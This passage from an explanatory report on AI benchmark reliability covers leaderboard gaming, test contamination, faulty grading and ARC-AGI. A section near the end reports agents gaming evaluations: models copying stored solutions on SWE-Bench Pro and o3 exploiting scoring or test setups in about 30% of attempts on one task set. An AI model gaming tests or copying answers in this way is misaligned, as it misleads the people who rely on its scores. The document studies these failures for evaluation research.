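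*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, argues that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's job. It adds that the effect of luck on a score shrinks as new users vote. If a developer chooses a model based on 3,000 votes and the model then receives 3,000 more, the combined score keeps half of the lucky gain. A score based only on the new votes would keep none of it.

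The two sides also disagree about whether access was fair. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says it published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for. It also says large companies submit more models because they build more. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

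Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a set of rules last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test many variants in private. If a developer later releases one, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes have come in. Waiting for new votes corrects reasonably well for variants that scored high by luck, but not for those that voters consistently prefer for reasons other than ability.

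### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a version of its Maverick model took second place on LMArena. Meta acknowledged that this was an "experimental chat version", different from the one people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It fell to fifth place under LMArena's style control setting, which adjusts scores for length and formatting. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

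New votes would not have corrected the experimental version's score, because new voters would have liked its style too. This illustrates the causal mechanism and probably the adversarial one. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name. Customising the model to appeal to voters was still gaming, because gaming doesn't require breaking a rule.

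Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied the more serious accusation that the company had trained its models on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. Using different models in this way is misleading even if every score is accurate, because readers will assume that one model achieved them all.

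The fall from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference between the two versions. Many models had nearly the same score, so a small change could move a model many places. The Decoder also notes that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above some widely used Claude models, which suggests that rank on this leaderboard was a rough guide to ability even for models that nobody had customised.

Developers can also adapt a model to Arena by training it on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared the copies' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, on which the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

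LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes and therefore can't show that the same training would raise a score on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues rely on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that this correlation would hold for models trained on Arena prompts. The MMLU comparison is also weaker than it looks, because practice at open-ended conversation would not obviously help with multiple-choice questions about law or chemistry. The trained copies may have become better at answering the kind of prompts Arena users write. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

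### Why ImageNet rankings survived

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for almost a decade. If they had gradually fitted their models to those pictures, the models should have done worse on new ones, and the most recent models should have lost the most accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. They collected new pictures from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could.

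Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, equal to about five years of progress, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and the newer ones did not lose more. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so the best model's lead grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. The better models' lead grew even more on CIFAR-10.

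Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably harder. They had asked crowd workers whether each picture showed the object in its label. In one new ImageNet test set, an average of 73% of workers agreed with the label, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original. In another, 93% agreed, and models scored 2.1 points higher. Small decisions about which pictures to keep can therefore change scores by 14 points. But agreement on the original pictures was only 71%, so by this measure even the set with the large drop should have been slightly easier than the original. Difficulty is therefore not a complete explanation. The experiment also can't rule out that reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would make the scores misleading without changing the models' ranking.

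The result is surprising because, in theory, reusing a test can inflate a score much more than picking the luckiest of many tries. Suppose a person who knows none of the answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best set will get about 51.6% right. But if the person reverses every set that scored below 50% and then answers each question by majority vote across all the sets, the combined answers will score about 60% on this test and 50% on a new one.

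Image researchers did nothing like this, and Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reusing the test did so little harm. One comes from the Ladder, a method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for machine learning competitions. Entrants see a new score only if it clearly beats their previous best, so they learn little from small, lucky improvements. Researchers may follow a similar rule informally if they mostly build on methods that clearly beat the previous record.

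The other reason is that researchers test only a narrow range of models. They train networks in similar ways on the same pictures, rather than submitting arbitrary lists of answers. Recht and colleagues found that many of these networks made the same mistakes on CIFAR-10, which leaves less variation to select from. Their experiments could not show which of the two explanations matters more.

The test's large size probably helped too. The original ImageNet test set used in these comparisons has 50,000 pictures, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Picking the best of 1,000 equally good models would raise the top score by about 0.6 points through luck, which is tiny compared with the decade's real progress.

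*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that a high score on a fixed benchmark can't, by construction, show that a model will perform well when conditions change. This is true if "show" means "prove", but the ImageNet replication provides some evidence that models can keep their rankings after a modest change in the test, even when their scores change.

### Whether this carries over to language models

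The ImageNet result is less reassuring about language models. ImageNet competitors mostly used a fixed set of training pictures, so they could adapt to the test only through their scores. Developers of language models choose their own training data, much of it from the web, where test questions may also appear. Even if they remove every such question, they can add material that resembles a benchmark and keep whatever raises the score. This gives them a much wider range of models to choose from, which weakens one of Recht and colleagues' two explanations.

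The informal version of the Ladder may also be weaker, because a company can run a benchmark on hundreds of intermediate versions of a model and see every score, including small improvements that no one would publish. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such repeated evaluation can fit a model to a benchmark even if no questions leak, and recommends treating new benchmarks as temporary signals.

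Many language benchmarks are also far smaller than ImageNet. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If a developer picked the best of 27 equally good versions, luck could raise the score by as much as 5.7 points. The real gain would be lower because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right. The same upper limit on ImageNet is only about 0.4 points.

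The closest equivalent of the ImageNet experiment for language models is GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which some models scored up to 8% higher on the old problems than on the new ones. If such gaps are much larger for some models than for others, they can change which model ranks first. It is unclear from the gaps how much repeated testing contributes to them, however, because a model that had seen the old problems in training would also score higher on them.

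## Leaked answers, shortcuts and faulty grading

A model can earn credit on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The best-known way this happens is contamination, or training on test questions. A model can also rely on an unintended clue in the questions, or pass because the grading is faulty. A score alone doesn't show whether any of this happened, and the available checks can miss real cases and raise false alarms.

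### How test questions get into training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways benchmark questions get into training data. Developers collect text from the web, including the files in which benchmark makers publish their questions and the blog posts and teaching materials that discuss them. Sets of practice questions for training may contain similar items, and some developers add test questions on purpose. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people quickly copy new benchmarks into forums and other datasets, so excluding the original file isn't enough. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's output.

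Benchmark makers add to the problem by recycling questions. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, which models may already have seen.

A leak can be exact or paraphrased. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. A training text about Anna, who posts three-page letters to both her cousins every Monday and Friday, would share almost no wording with the problem but teach the same calculation. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts "domain-level" contamination, in which the training questions come from the same source as the test, such as the other half of the same benchmark.

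That last category is very broad. GSM8K comes with its own training questions, and by this definition a developer who used them as intended would contaminate the model, even though practicing on them can teach it a real skill.

### Searching the training data

The standard check for leaked test material looks for runs of consecutive words that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. Requiring a long run misses paraphrases, but allowing a short one flags common phrases that aren't evidence of a leak. Even a long match can be a false alarm if, for example, a reading test quotes a famous passage that was in the training data without the test's questions.

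Developers can also compare meanings with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small language models, combines both methods. It looks for shared five-word runs, giving more weight to rare ones, and uses embeddings to search the questions and instructions from the later stages of training. It counts a match as contamination only if the training item also asks for the same thing as the test question.

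Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested how much the usual filters miss. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3, including all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the rest. For each test question, they used embeddings to find the closest matches in the training data, then had a language model judge whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test question.

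They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best single filter would have removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. Olmo's data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. Olmo's developers had reported scores on ZebraLogic and have since fixed the error.

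The 76% figure is less reliable than it looks, because a problem counts as leaked if any of its 100 closest matches is a duplicate. If the judge wrongly marked just 1.4% of matches as duplicates, it would flag 76% of problems (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰) even if none had leaked. In a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge wrongly marked up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the pairs it flagged, which should have removed many of these errors. The judge also missed some duplicates, and the search left out 99% of the early training data, so the true figure could be higher. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates.

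Only developers can run such searches on most commercial models, because they rarely publish their training data.

### GSM1k

Outsiders can instead write a new test that closely resembles the old one and see whether scores fall, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people about $180,000 to write and check new problems without help from language models. The resulting set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that match GSM8K's in number of steps and size of answers.

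A fall in scores is evidence of contamination only if the new test is no harder than the old one, so Zhang and colleagues checked this in three ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two models that came out before GSM8K or had trained only on earlier data did about equally well on both.

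| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, while the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Even the models with large drops solved many problems they could not have seen, so memorised answers explain only part of their scores. Chance typically moves these differences by 1 to 2 points. GSM1k may also be slightly easier than GSM8K. If so, a model whose score did not drop could still have had a small unfair advantage on GSM8K.

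Leading developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or their models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflated scores, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. If they are right, GSM1k can show that a strong model gained little from any old questions it saw, but not whether it saw them.

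Contamination probably doesn't explain all the drops either. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's questions also tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with synthetic data, which may have taught it GSM8K's typical solutions without the questions. Choosing the version of a model that scores best on GSM8K could also produce a drop.

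The drops also depend on the prompt. With the standard prompt, a DeepSeek mathematics model scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 3 points higher on GSM1k. With another prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 6.4 points lower on GSM1k. The first prompt probably led it to write answers in a form the grading program didn't recognise, which would have hidden the drop.

GSM1k is now of little use for testing the best models, because they score close to full marks on grade-school arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish the questions by June 2025, after which they could leak like any others.

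### How much exposure raises a score

A more direct way to measure the effect of a leak is to cause one deliberately. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each. Nothing in a task indicates which answer is right, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half of the tasks and another copy on the answers to the rest, then compared the two copies on every task. This rules out the possibility that the leaked tasks were easier.

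Seeing each answer record 32 times in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The largest gain, from 25.0% to 35.7%, was only about a seventh of what perfect recall would have produced, so seeing an answer in training doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it. These numbers can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because ordinary questions can be solved by reasoning and the effect depends on how strongly the extra training changes the model.

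Spiesberger and colleagues measured how paraphrased leaks affect scores on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of the puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on those puzzles, and by just as much on the other half, which it had not seen in any form. The model didn't improve on a separate set of detective puzzles. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model got better at one benchmark's style of question but not at related tasks. However, Olmo's score on the detective puzzles was close to guessing throughout, so that test could easily have missed a real improvement.

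They then tested a rate of duplicates they considered realistic. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training items. Three small models trained with MuSR duplicates at that rate scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen puzzles than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than half of that difference arose because the clean-data model got worse during training.

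This amount of duplicate training data is realistic for MBPP but perhaps not for MuSR, because MBPP contains exercises that programmers write all the time, such as flattening a nested list, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR's puzzles. Practice on MBPP duplicates also raised Olmo's score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned something useful beyond MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that leaks make benchmark gains hard to interpret, but they don't conclude that the gains are illusory.

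### Looking for traces in a finished model

If the training data is secret, testers can look for traces of a leak in the model's answers. For example, they can hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Because there are many possible wrong answers, an exact match suggests that the model has seen the question. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites a study in which some commercial models could supply the hidden option. The method can raise false alarms when a wrong answer is easy to guess, such as Sydney in a question asking for the capital of Australia.

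Other methods measure how confident a model is in its answers, since models are often more confident about text they have seen. But a model may also be confident because a question is easy or its wording is common.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods on models they had contaminated themselves. At first, the best method ranked a question the model had seen above one it hadn't about 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Later training made the contamination harder to detect, but more than half of the unfair gain in scores remained. When the researchers instead contaminated models that were already good at reasoning, almost every method did about as well as guessing. Those models had also become more confident about similar questions they had never seen, which left little difference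 to detect.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* also cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable method for detecting leaked test data, so a check that finds no leak can't rule one out. But the paper goes too far when it attributes good benchmark performance in general to test data in training, because some models did just as well on the new questions in GSM1k.

### Clever Hans and surface clues

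A model can also get the right answer for the wrong reason without having seen the question before. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Questioners unconsciously changed their posture when the taps reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop at that signal.

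Researchers call this shortcut learning when a machine does it. In a well-known language example, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. Crowd workers had written the second sentences, and they often made a sentence false by adding a word such as "nobody" or "not". Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple program could correctly classify about 67% of the pairs in SNLI, a popular dataset for this task, without reading the first sentence. Random guessing would get about a third right.

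Hiding part of the question, as they did, is an easy way to find such clues, but it misses those that depend on both parts, such as how many words the two sentences share. It can also raise a false alarm about a particular model, which may not have relied on the clue. Benchmark makers can prevent the simplest clues when they design the test. Singh, for example, spread the right answers evenly over the four positions, so a model that always picked the first option would do no better than one that guessed at random.

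### Rewording and renumbering the questions

Perturbation tests change details that shouldn't matter to someone who understands the question, such as its wording or numbers. If a model's scores fall sharply, it was probably relying on memorised answers or superficial patterns.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from the MATH benchmark. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at around 100 copies scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, no better than those of uncontaminated models. The contaminated models had memorised the solutions word for word and learned no usable mathematics from them.

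This result does not carry over well to larger models. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and could solve essentially none of the problems without a leak. Larger models can benefit from a leak even when the test is reworded. In Singh's experiment, exposure still raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.3 points after a paraphrase, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points after deeper changes to the task's structure. The models that Spiesberger and colleagues trained improved even on puzzles that had not leaked. So a large drop on a reworded test suggests contamination, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out.

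Perturbation tests can also understate a capable model's ability. Changing 20 × 15 to 23 × 17 makes a problem harder, and careless rewording can make it ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the answers in GSM1k to keep the difficulty comparable. They also point out that changing only the numbers produces little variety, so a model that has learned the solution to each template can pass without being able to solve other kinds of problems.

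### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, which must then pass automatic tests that the model can't see. The benchmark is called "Verified" because in 2024 three engineers checked each problem for faults.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't mention.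 The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems in the audit, which were ones that o3 found difficult. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. If they were impossible to solve fairly, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

OpenAI also looked for signs of exposure by having GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the official fix and might have revealed it, so OpenAI used another model to check for such leaks. The method can also miss exposure, because a model may benefit from having seen a solution that it can't recite. OpenAI did not say how many of the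 500 problems were affected, and the examples alone can't show how much exposure raised any model's score.

Faulty tests usually lower scores, but they can also give an advantage to models that have seen the answers. An overly strict test rejects a good solution that uses a different function name, but accepts one from a model that remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled that a later release of the software had added an option required by the tests but not by the description.

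### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents (models that can run programs and act over many steps) investigated them, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Engineers who separately reviewed the same 286 tasks judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

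*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's estimate, because some broken tasks are too easy to pass rather than impossible. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers in OpenAI's audit most often chose weak tests, which let incomplete work pass, as the main fault. The agents found this fault in only 4.1%.

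The top score of 80.3% is suspicious because it means the model passed about 587 tasks, when only 482 to 531 are sound, depending on whose count is right. The model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. It may have done so because the tests were weak, because it guessed what a strict test required, or because it had access to the answers.

A simple check for faulty grading is to submit the official solutions and see whether they pass. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with a widely used grading program for mathematics and found that it marked only about 70% of the official MATH solutions as correct. They helped its developers fix the error, which had been lowering models' scores. But the check can't detect overly strict tests like those in SWE-bench Verified, because the official solution always passes them. To find those, evaluators need correct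 solutions that differ from the official one. They also need deliberately incomplete solutions to find tests that are too weak.

### Agents that find answers or interfere with the grading

An agent can also look for the answer during the test. The Decoder article *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied stored solutions instead of solving the tasks. A blog post by the software company Hyrax (2026) suggests that over half of the apparent successes may have come from retrieved answers. That figure is second-hand, so it deserves little weight, but even a much smaller share could change which model ranks first.

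Other agents have interfered with the scoring. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring or the test setup in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it did so in fewer than 1% of attempts. The rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model will cheat on another.

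Testers can detect an agent copying stored answers by reading the record of what it did, but a long run produces more text than people can check closely. Automatic monitors can read all of it but may flag innocent behaviour, since engineers also consult a project's history when fixing a fault. Testers can also remove the stored answers and run the test again. A large fall in the score suggests the agent had been copying, unless the change also removed information an honest programmer would have used.

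## Tests built to resist preparation

Looking for leaks and copied answers is slow and rarely conclusive, so some researchers have tried to design tests on which preparation would hardly help. The longest-running attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet started in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series and an annual contest. The series has three versions so far, and AI systems have nearly mastered the first two.

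### How the puzzles work

An ARC puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the benchmark, includes a puzzle with only two example pairs. The starting grids contain short red lines, and the rule is to add light blue diamonds that are symmetrical about those lines.

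Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test taker has two attempts and gets credit only if every cell is right. A language model receives the grids as rows of digits, one digit for each colour.

The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. They assume only the basic ideas on Chollet's list of priors, which psychologists call core knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says children typically have these ideas before the age of four. The public training puzzles introduce all the core knowledge that the hidden ones need. Each puzzle also has its own rule, so memorising one solution doesn't solve the next.

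ARC-AGI-2, the second version, has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The foundation uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models. These run on their developers' computers, so a developer could in principle record the questions. Recorded questions are less useful than a leaked benchmark file because they come without answers, but people could supply most of the answers, since they can solve most of these puzzles in minutes. The foundation keeps the other set fully private and uses it for the final contest scores. Entrants submit their programs, which run without internet access.

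The foundation also checks that people can solve the puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, it tested more than 400 people in San Diego, in person and on rented computers to keep the puzzles from leaking, according to AI Engineer's account of a talk by its president, Gregory Kamradt. At least two people had to solve each puzzle in the hidden sets.

The foundation therefore puts human performance at 100%, but that figure describes the group as a whole. The two-solver rule can admit puzzles that most people fail. If each person had only a 30% chance of solving a puzzle and ten people tried it, at least two would succeed about 85% of the time. Vahdati and colleagues note that the average participant solved 60% of the puzzles, so a machine that scores 70% does better than that, although it seems 30 points short of human performance.

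### From 20% to nearly full marks

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first contest on ARC-AGI-1. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Similar programs dominated for three more years. Language models did badly, even as they became much larger and passed many other tests.

Scores rose when systems began to do more computation during the test. One method, test-time training, briefly retrains a network on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. ARC Prize (2024) reported that this method helped raise the best contest score from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 passed 75%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. o3 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers,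 and its computing could cost about $4,500 for one puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format but harder rules. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or decide from the context which rule applies. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of these puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the older ones. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, May 2025) reports a score of 3% for o3. The later scores in this table come from Vahdati and colleagues and from ARC Prize's *Results*.

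| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | – | 3% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Above 96% | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% |

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are both now saturated. ARC-AGI-2 has only 120 puzzles, so the 2-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9 points. Ten models score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They probably all fail the same one or two puzzles, which may be ambiguous or have a faulty answer.

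Progress in the offline contest was even faster. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. These programs couldn't look up answers or call a commercial model during the test, so the hidden puzzles had probably not leaked to them.

Part of the explanation is that the contest entries could use much stronger models. The 2025 winner used a model with 4 billion parameters. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that used a freely available model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on the contest's hardware. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another stage inspected and revised the results. The entry scored 87.22% on the leaderboard that entrants see during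 the contest. It had twelve hours to run, or about three minutes per puzzle if it had to solve all 240 hidden ones. Frieder attributes the score to many separate improvements in design and training.

Older methods were still of some use. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles without any neural network, by searching for short programs that explained the examples. Combining this program with the 2025 winner raised the contest score to 31.53%, which suggests the two solved partly different puzzles.

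### Practising on millions of similar puzzles

The hidden puzzles were designed to prevent memorisation, and as far as anyone knows they have not leaked. But they resemble the public ones closely enough that a developer can practise for them without seeing them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how this could work.

A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the same style and then try to solve them. Software can easily check the solutions because a grid is either right or wrong. For example, if the model invents a puzzle by writing a short program that rotates every red shape, running that program on a new grid gives the correct answer. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, then repeats the process with the improved model. This can produce millions of puzzles, enough that most hidden ones will be close to something in the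 training data.

The strategy resembles the table of stored situations that Chollet warned about in 2019. It works better with models that can reason, because the nearest practice puzzle no longer has to match the test puzzle very closely. The foundation believes that leading models have benefited from this kind of practice on both versions of the benchmark, whether or not anybody planned it.

Contest teams openly practise on similar puzzles, as the rules allow. Vahdati and colleagues note that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24%. This is evidence that practice helps, but also that even this much was not enough for a small model. The leading models' much higher scores probably also reflect better reasoning, especially since the same models improved on many other tests at the same time.

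Practising on a million similar puzzles is legitimate preparation for a test of skill at grid puzzles. But the foundation wants a high score to mean that a system can handle problems its developers did not prepare it for, and a high score after such practice is much weaker evidence of that. For the foundation's purpose, the practice is gaming, even though it makes the model better at the puzzles.

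### What Gemini 3's colours prove

The foundation's main evidence comes from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. The prompt gave the grids as digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and called 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use the same colours for those digits.

The model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training and recognised the format. If it had picked two different colours at random from a list of ten, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of matching both digits. The standard colour code for computer terminals doesn't explain the match either, because in that code 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

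However, the example doesn't show that Google had seen hidden puzzles or had trained the model on artificial ones. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, together with programs that display them in colour, so the training data of any model trained on a large part of the web probably includes the colour code. Training on the public puzzles is allowed, and knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge in their report on the 2025 contest that they can't tell whether the preparation was intentional or how much it raised scores.

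A more informative experiment would give models the same hidden puzzles with the digits shuffled or replaced by unfamiliar symbols. The rules would stay the same for a solver who worked them out from the examples. A large fall in scores would suggest that the models depended on the familiar format. But if the scores didn't fall, the models could still have learned the most common kinds of rules by practicing on similar puzzles.

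### A 7-million-parameter puzzle solver

In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. It has 7 million parameters, about 1/25,000 as many as the model in Frieder's entry. It starts with a rough answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and can repeat this cycle up to 16 times.

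The Tiny Recursive Model can't hold a conversation or write a program, so its result shows that a system can solve nearly half of ARC-AGI-1 without general intelligence. Results from other small systems support this. In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles. CompressARC, which is even smaller at 76,000 parameters, learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It spends about 20 minutes on each one, searching for a compact description of the examples, and solves at least 20% of the puzzles.

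Vakde offers a plausible reason why such small networks can succeed. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the training puzzles contain every concept that the evaluation puzzles require. A network can therefore generalise, though only narrowly, by learning a limited set of concepts, such as reflecting shapes or filling in gaps, and recombining them.

Vahdati and colleagues see these results as support for Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning, since the networks achieve a lot with very little data. That efficiency is also compatible with the less flattering interpretation, because a small network can learn one family of puzzles efficiently and still be unable to learn anything else. Chollet's definition refers to efficiency over a range of tasks, and the range here is one kind of puzzle.

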